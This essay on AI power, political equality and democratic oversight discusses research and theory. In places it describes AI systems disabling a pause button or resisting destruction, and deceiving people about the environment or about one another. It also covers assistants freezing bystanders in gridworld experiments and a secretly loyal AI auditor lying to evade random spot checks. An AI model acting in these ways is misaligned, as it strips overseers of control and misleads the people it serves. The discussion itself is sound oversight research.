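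People also want pleasure, friendship and an absence of pain for their own sake, and extra options don't replace these. Their goals might also not be their own. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of an AI assistant that leads someone to believe a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. That person could still decide whether to clear the land, so they could bring about just as many outcomes, but they would be basing their choice on false information.

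### The key, the door and the off switch

The 2025 proposal includes one small experiment. A simulated robot shared a grid with a simulated person who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, so Heitzig and Potham counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, because nobody had rewarded the robot for any of these steps. But with only one person on the grid, the experiment couldn't test how the formula divides power between people. The 2026 paper has no new experiments and defers testing to a later paper.

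Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI system might behave in a way people dislike. It would usually divide resources equally between two people, but it might give everything to one of them if power rose steeply with resources. Suppose there are ten units of computing power and nobody can do anything useful with fewer than ten. An equal split leaves both people with 0 bits of power, so giving all ten units to one person improves the score without lowering anyone's power. AI may well have this structure, since half the computers needed to train a leading model don't produce half a leading model. The system could avoid the problem if the two people could share the computers or take turns.

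The system would usually let people pause it, because they would lose its help only for a while, but it would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good. If it estimated that its help was very useful, it might disable the pause button too. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits with the system's help and 90 without it. The system keeps the pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it at any given moment is below about one in 11. People would therefore lose the ability to pause the system when they most wanted to use the button.

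Heitzig and Potham also expect that the gap in power between humans and AI could widen. A system doing scientific research might tell people everything it discovered, including some results that only it could understand. People's power would then rise, but less than the system's. The formula doesn't penalise this because it counts only human power. They think it debatable whether the gap is a problem if people keep gaining power.

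The formula estimates what people can achieve given how the AI system is expected to behave, which could be a serious problem. If the system could block someone's plans but almost certainly wouldn't, that person keeps a high score. Pettit would say that the system dominates them anyway. People living under a kind AI master could have excellent scores that would collapse if the system's behaviour changed. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people, so that it avoids making them depend on it. That would help, provided the system didn't underestimate how badly things could go.

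The system might also deceive people about one another. If everyone would do better by cooperating but each person expects the others to cheat, the system could raise the score by persuading them all that the others are trustworthy. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for creating such false beliefs.

### When an assistant helps only one person

Most AI assistants work for one user and ignore everyone else's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a bystander. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 25-square grid with boxes in the way. The user and the bystander each tried to reach goals that kept moving. The assistant learned either to increase the user's control over what happened next or to help with the goal it inferred the user had.

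Yang and colleagues measured how much the bystander's actions affected the bystander's situation three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. Each row below covers 100 randomly generated layouts:

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant increased the user's control | Bystander disempowered when it pursued the user's likely goal |
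|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. Some blocked the bystander's way by accident. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no reason to go there. The assistant that pursued the user's likely goal often froze the bystander, probably because this kept them out of the user's way. The other kind of assistant assumed the bystander would wander when it made its plans, so it gained less by freezing them.

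The results suggest that an assistant's objective matters more as its abilities grow. The two objectives produced similar rates of harm with the weaker assistants, but with the strongest, the rate was 27% under one and 96% under the other. A more capable assistant may also have more ways to help its user without affecting anyone else, so it doesn't necessarily hurt bystanders more.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that increased the sum of the user's and the bystander's control. They tested it on 106 layouts in which an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. It improved the bystander's position in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. With more bystanders, an assistant that increased a plain sum could still sacrifice one of them whenever the others gained enough. A formula like Heitzig and Potham's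 might prevent some of this, but neither team has reported testing it with several people.

These are tiny artificial worlds, and their simulated bystanders never learn to avoid the assistant or complain to its owner. Still, the cause of the harm isn't specific to grids. An assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to meet, and the manager may never notice. If rich people can afford more capable assistants, many small losses of this kind could make influence much less equal without anyone intending it.

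### Who would choose the setting?

An assistant that considers bystanders needs a weight for their power relative to its user's. Yang and colleagues weighted the two equally and acknowledged that there is no correct answer to check this against. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require ξ to be above zero but don't determine its value. Heitzig and Potham treat that choice as a moral one and don't say who should make it.

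At present the companies that train AI systems would choose how much inequality of power to accept, and they would have a reason to pick a value of ξ that suited their customers or themselves. A public vote in which everyone counted equally would be fairer, though people would need to understand the question. Organisers could show them groups like the three above, ask which they preferred, and work out which values of ξ matched their answers.

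They would have to vote on more than ξ. Someone also has to decide which goals count, and adding 50 versions of a goal that only rich people can achieve would make the rich look more powerful without changing anyone's life. The system could also raise the calculated score through its assumptions about how people behave, for example by assuming that they are better at reaching their goals than they are. The public would therefore learn fairly little from ξ unless the company also published the goals and assumptions.

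A company that set ξ at 0.1 could truthfully say it had designed its AI to dislike inequality. That could mislead people, because the AI would still prefer giving one person a trillion options and nine others two each to giving all ten people four each.

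## How can an equal say be combined with effective control?

Eight billion people can't run an AI system together, but they could have equal control over the few who run it. Similarly, Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling those in power.

### What shared control requires

For Pettit, control is influence that gives something a direction. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham, 2015) repeats Pettit's example of a road junction. Someone who stands in the middle waving their arms influences the traffic but only causes chaos, while a police officer directing it has control.

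*Democratic control*, a chapter of Pettit's 2012 book, says that people's influence over government must be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Influence is individualised if each person has it, not just the public as a whole, so anyone must be able to contest a decision. Unconditioned influence doesn't depend on the government's goodwill, and a public that is ready to resist secures it. Influence is efficacious if it shapes what the government does, which requires protecting it from lobbyists and electoral pressures. Facebook's users each had one vote, but their influence depended on the company's goodwill and changed almost nothing.

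Someone can interfere with your choices without dominating you. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), Pettit imagines that you keep taking foreign trips on impulse, so you give him your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday night and he refuses, he interferes with your weekend plans, but on terms you set.

A state differs from the friend with the passport because nobody chose to set it up and it has to deal with everyone at once. You can't reasonably demand more control over it than other people have. Pettit therefore proposes a "tough-luck" test. Suppose officials approve a data centre next to your house. If people share control properly, you can regard the decision as bad luck rather than a sign that the officials were hostile or indifferent to you. The decision can pass even if an official did dislike you, as long as a properly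 run process would have led to it anyway.

Good decisions alone are not enough to pass the test. Pettit imagines a committee that always decides on grounds everyone considers relevant. It still dominates people, because nobody can make it decide that way. An AI company that publishes sensible principles and follows them voluntarily is in the same position. Pettit would add competitive elections, limits on the influence of money, independent auditors, courts, and a constitution that is hard to amend. He admits that countries rarely have all of these working well.

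Ingham found a gap in Pettit's theory. Pettit wants people to push the government in a direction accepted by everyone who is willing to live with others as equals. But the institutions he proposes only stop the government from breaking norms that everyone shares, and a policy that nobody accepts can still respect all of those norms.

Ingham's example applies equally well to AI. Suppose a government can leave a type of AI unregulated, license it or ban it, and prefers those options in that order. Its two citizens both believe that someone must check dangerous AI, which rules out leaving it unregulated. One of them also believes that nobody should build it. The government chooses licensing, which she finds unacceptable.

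She then drops both principles and decides that the public should share in AI's profits, which only the licensing scheme would achieve. She now supports what the government is already doing. But the two citizens no longer share the principle that ruled out unregulated AI, so the government switches to leaving AI unregulated, which both find unacceptable for different reasons. Ingham proves that a government constrained only by shared norms will sometimes respond perversely like this, unless one citizen's views determine everything it does.

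An ordinary vote would solve the problem here, because both citizens would vote against unregulated AI. Shared principles can limit what those in charge may do, but people also need to vote on what those in charge do within those limits. Even if Anthropic's 2023 public exercise had been binding, it would have left the company free to settle the questions that divided the two groups of participants, because it kept only the statements that both groups supported.

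### Can officials have more power and still be equals?

Elected officials have far more power over laws than voters do. In *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, Ingham (2021) argues that this is compatible with equality as long as the officials' extra power isn't arbitrary. He calls power arbitrary unless its holder faces constraints so strong that everyone expects the holder to ignore their own tastes, friendships and interests.

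His main example is a workers' cooperative that appoints one member as manager. She alone decides who gets which job, but the others review her decisions every year against clear criteria, and she loses her job and her membership if she fails to meet them. Nobody has a reason to flatter her, because everyone knows it won't work. If the penalty were mild and the reviewers rarely noticed favouritism, her colleagues would start trying to please her, and she would become their superior.

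This suggests a practical test for the people who run AI. If a prime minister has to stay on good terms with the head of an AI company to keep the country's hospitals running, the company head has arbitrary power, even if they use it politely.

Choosing who has power isn't enough to make it safe. Ingham points out that an enslaved person who could pick a new owner from a list would still have an owner. Likewise, a choice between three AI companies doesn't by itself make customers the equals of the people who run those companies.

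Voters, unlike officials, should have arbitrary power, since they may vote however they like. Ingham thinks they should all have the same amount of it, but equal votes don't guarantee this. In another of his examples, armed racists promise to beat up a man if he votes. His ballot would count as much as anyone's, but politicians can ignore him because they expect him to stay at home. An AI company that could cut off its critics' access to a service they needed might reduce their influence in a similar but milder way.

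Ingham's condition doesn't guarantee public control, though. If shareholders were certain to dismiss any manager who failed to maximise profit, everyone would expect the manager to ignore personal feelings. The manager's power would then not be arbitrary in Ingham's sense, but the public would have no say in how the manager used it. For the public to have control, it must also help set the criteria for how power is used.

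People disagree about how closely officials should follow the public's wishes. In *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, Bistagnino (2025) says Kolodny thinks voters must be able to choose and remove officials, limit them by law and also direct their decisions. Bistagnino objects that this leaves representatives merely carrying out instructions, whereas good ones also argue with voters, persuade them and are persuaded by them. Some follow their own judgement, and others speak for people who can't vote for them.

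Bistagnino adds that Kolodny faces a dilemma. If only officials who carry out the voters' wishes are legitimate, he has to reject these other kinds of representative. If it is enough for officials to serve the public interest, rule by unelected experts could be legitimate too.

Kolodny replies that his view leaves room for persuasion. Representatives may argue for an unpopular policy, or do what they expect voters to want at the next election. They act undemocratically only if they go ahead after failing to convince the public. Otherwise, he says, we could have "a highly deliberative autocracy", in which people discuss every issue vigorously but one person decides them all. An AI company that interviews 81,000 users and then does what it thinks best is fairly close to this.

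He answers the dilemma by distinguishing levels of power. Flight attendants and professors have limited authority over people, so it is enough that they use it for impersonal reasons and with no more discretion than they need. The highest offices of the state have so much power that members of the public must also have equal influence over them. Someone who runs a chatbot that users can easily leave is closer to a flight attendant, but someone who runs the AI that courts, banks and the army depend on is closer to a head of state, so the public would need equal influence over them too, however expert and well-intentioned they were.

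### When is control by a few accountable?

Control by a few counts as accountable only if other people can find out what the few are doing, judge it, punish it and replace those responsible, and if the few can't take these powers away. Each condition can fail while the others hold:

| What others must be able to do | How those in control could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Learn what they do | Keep records and rules secret |
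| Judge it | Set aims so vague that any result meets them |
| Punish it | Become so rich that fines don't hurt |
| Replace them | Be the only people who can operate the system |
| Keep all four powers | Change the law, or build AI that obeys only them |

Small weaknesses at each stage of oversight add up. If outsiders discover 80% of serious misconduct, judge 80% of those cases correctly and act on 80% of their correct judgements, they correct only about half of the misconduct.

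The United States and Anthropic each meet only some of these conditions. The American government hadn't published its rules for releasing AI models by early November 2026, and the public can't replace Anthropic's trustees.

Accountability differs from good behaviour because the few can't take these powers away. Pettit notes that people can treat limits on officials as constitutional constraints or as ideals that officials ought to live up to. Only the constraints protect people from an official who stops caring about the ideals. Ingham describes a judge with a job for life who answers to nobody but follows the law to protect her reputation. Concern for reputation may be enough when a judge has no stake in the case. But people who run powerful AI will usually have a large stake in what they decide, and they may not have to worry about their reputation if they control what the public hears.

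### Everyone sets the aims and a few do the work

One way to combine an equal say with effective control is to let everyone vote on what AI should do and on who runs it, and leave daily decisions to a small board. Voters could decide how much risk of an accident to accept and which jobs AI may never do. The board would report on how well it had met these aims, and voters could dismiss it early. IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology, discusses the objection that voting on everything would make people see politics as a chore and learn less about the issues.

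If voters had an equal say in setting the aims and a board carried them out, humanity could keep most of its total control over AI, because the board could respond to an emergency in minutes. The board would have more power than the voters, but little of that power would be arbitrary if the aims were clear.

The arrangement fails if voters can't tell a bad board from an unlucky one. Suppose a competent board has a serious accident in 10% of its terms and a careless one in 30%. If voters dismiss every board that has a serious accident and keep the rest, they will dismiss 10% of competent boards and keep 70% of careless ones.

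Counting near misses would make it much easier to tell competent boards from careless ones. If a competent board averages two near misses per term, a careless one averages six, and the near misses occur independently, dismissing any board with four or more would remove 14% of competent boards and keep only 15% of careless ones. But every board would then have a reason to hide its near misses, so someone else would have to count them.

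Dismissal can also come too late. If a board can do irreversible damage in a week and voters need three months to remove it, it isn't accountable to them in any useful sense. Voters would need somebody who could suspend the board at once, and the AI would have to stop obeying the board immediately. Even then, the legal right to dismiss someone doesn't guarantee that the dismissal will last. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was reinstated within days.

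A permanent minority could lose every vote on aims, and a board that followed the majority's aims perfectly would make this worse. Its members need rights that the majority can't vote away, and courts that can enforce those rights.

### Making it easier to stop than to proceed

A group can also keep votes equal and require more of them to approve dangerous steps. If four of five voters must agree before a company may train a powerful new system, the proposal passes in 6 of the 32 possible combinations of yes and no votes, and any two voters can block it.

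The effect of a four-vote threshold depends entirely on what happens if the vote fails. If the company may go ahead unless four of the five vote to stop it, they stop it in only 6 of the 32 possible divisions, and any two voters can prevent this. Development goes ahead in the other 26, compared with 6 if four votes are needed to approve it, even though the votes are equal and the threshold is the same.

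Suppose each voter independently has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a system is dangerous:

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous system goes ahead | Chance that a safe system goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five must agree to proceed | 3% | 53% |
| Simple majority | 16% | 84% |
| Four of five must agree to stop | 47% | 97% |

Requiring four votes to proceed blocks nearly all the dangerous systems and almost half of the safe ones. If one proposed system in ten is dangerous, this rule does better than a simple majority only if releasing a dangerous system does at least 21 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That condition is easily met for a system that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for a chatbot that is sometimes rude.

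The design treats people equally but favors the default outcome, so two people who want that outcome can prevail over three who don't. This is easier to justify when the default is reversible. A group that delays a safe system can approve it next year, but it may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous one. Waiting may still do serious harm, for instance to patients who need a drug the system would have found.

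In most countries, companies may develop AI unless a law stops them. A government that required a four-fifths vote for any new restriction would protect those companies, even if it described the rule as a safeguard against hasty decisions. The 63% of Americans who told pollsters they favoured a pause would be too few to impose one under that rule, but more than enough to stop the companies if continuing required a four-fifths vote.

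Companies could also resubmit a rejected system until it passed. With a 3% chance each time, a dangerous system would have about a 46% chance of passing at least once in 20 votes. That figure assumes that voters judge the system afresh each time. They wouldn't entirely, but lobbying between votes could make the problem worse. The rules could require new evidence before another vote. They would also have to define what counts as a new system, or a company could avoid a vote by calling its new system an update.

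Even a vote of five people is too slow if an AI system is already misbehaving. A group could let any one of five inspectors pause a system for a week, and require a majority to extend the pause. If each inspector raised a false alarm in 1% of weeks, false alarms would pause the system for two or three weeks a year. That seems acceptable for a system that could do great harm, though a hospital that relied on the system would need a backup.

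### Several projects and public bodies that check one another

Pettit argues in *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy* that the people can be sovereign under a constitution with several centres of power. He rejects the view that popular rule requires one elected leader or assembly to hold all the power. For AI, this could mean several companies or public projects, with regulators, courts and legislatures that can check them and one another.

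The European Union (EU) has the beginnings of such a system. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission can also demand technical documents and order companies to fix problems. Anyone may file a complaint, and people who work with AI companies can report violations confidentially.

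These powers address several of the conditions for accountability. Outsiders can learn about a model, judge it against published rules and punish its provider. The provider can't abolish the law by itself. The Commission can't replace a provider's leaders, but removing a model from the European market might persuade shareholders to do so. The complaint system gives each person some of the individualised influence that Pettit wants, though a right to complain is much weaker than a right to a decision.

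It is less clear whether the Commission can use its powers well. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points, which were due the previous August. That delay mainly affects rules that national authorities enforce, not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

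Fines may also be too small. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion could gain €1 billion by breaking a rule, with a one-in-five chance of getting caught. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, so the expected fine is only €300 million, which is less than the gain. If a fifth of the company's sales were European, losing them for a year would cost it €10 billion. That threat is much stronger, but the Commission might hesitate to carry it out if European hospitals and businesses relied on the model. Market access also gives regulators less leverage over a model that isn't yet on sale, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

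Several checks help much less if they aren't independent, for instance if all the bodies doing the checking rely on the same company report. More AI projects also mean more places where something can go wrong, which is a main reason given for having few holders of powerful AI.

The rules for combining the checks matter too. Suppose three bodies each independently have an even chance of wanting to halt a project. The project is halted in seven cases out of eight if any one of them can halt it, but in only one if all three must agree. A government could therefore make a company's projects harder to halt by adding more bodies whose agreement is required.

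The effect on equality is mixed. Europeans vote for their governments and the European Parliament, which choose the Commission, while people in Kenya or Brazil have no vote over either the Commission or the American companies it regulates. They may still benefit if a company makes its model safer everywhere to satisfy the Commission. Bistagnino would count this as representation of people outside the electorate, but those people can't remove a representative who serves them badly.

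### AI that helps people oversee AI

Most citizens and many legislators can't read a 300-page safety report or check a company's accounts. AI assistants could do this work cheaply, which would weaken the main reason large groups neglect oversight. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends making them widely available through public bodies, non-profits or certified companies. This would keep them from becoming another advantage for the rich.

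AI can also help a large group find out what it thinks. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) compares ways of doing this. An ordinary poll asks a sample of people fixed questions. Online tools such as Polis let people write their own statements and vote on each other's, as Anthropic's 2023 exercise did. Language models can go further by summarising thousands of free-form answers and showing where people agree, where they don't and why.

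Each method of summarizing public opinion involves a choice that few participants notice. A poll treats a small sample as if it were the whole public. A tool like Polis counts a statement as representative if people who otherwise differ like it, even if most people prefer another statement. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to explain these choices so that people can object to them. They also think the summaries should be used to help people reflect on what they want, not to make binding decisions for them.

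In some newer systems, a language model predicts how each person would rate a statement, and the predictions help to choose the final text. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people oppose a proposal and 450 support it. If the model predicts supporters correctly 95% of the time and opponents 85% of the time, it will count about 510 supporters. The proposal then wins, even though most people oppose it and the model counted everybody once. A vote based entirely on predictions wouldn't require asking anyone. Revel and Pénigaud recall a 1955 Isaac Asimov story that comes close to this, in which a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then chooses the government.

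The greater danger is that people will come to rely on AI assistants whose reviews they can't check, especially if an assistant shares the flaws of the AI it reviews. Using assistants from different developers would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

Mathematical proof offers a more independent check for some questions. *Engineering the future* suggests using AI to prove that a system has a particular property, such as an off switch that always works. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a short, simple program can check it, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. They still have to trust that the property they wrote down is the one they want. For example, a proof that the software always shuts down when it receives the switch's signal doesn't help if somebody has disconnected the switch. Nobody can yet prove anything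 as broad as "this system won't manipulate voters".

People can test an AI assistant's work by checking a random sample. If an AI auditor handled a million cases and got 1% of them wrong, a citizens' panel that checked 300 by hand would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if the auditor were secretly loyal to a company and lied in only ten cases, the panel would have a 0.3% chance of catching it. Those ten cases would probably be among the most important, such as whether to release a new model or renew an operator's contract, so people should examine every decision of that kind themselves.
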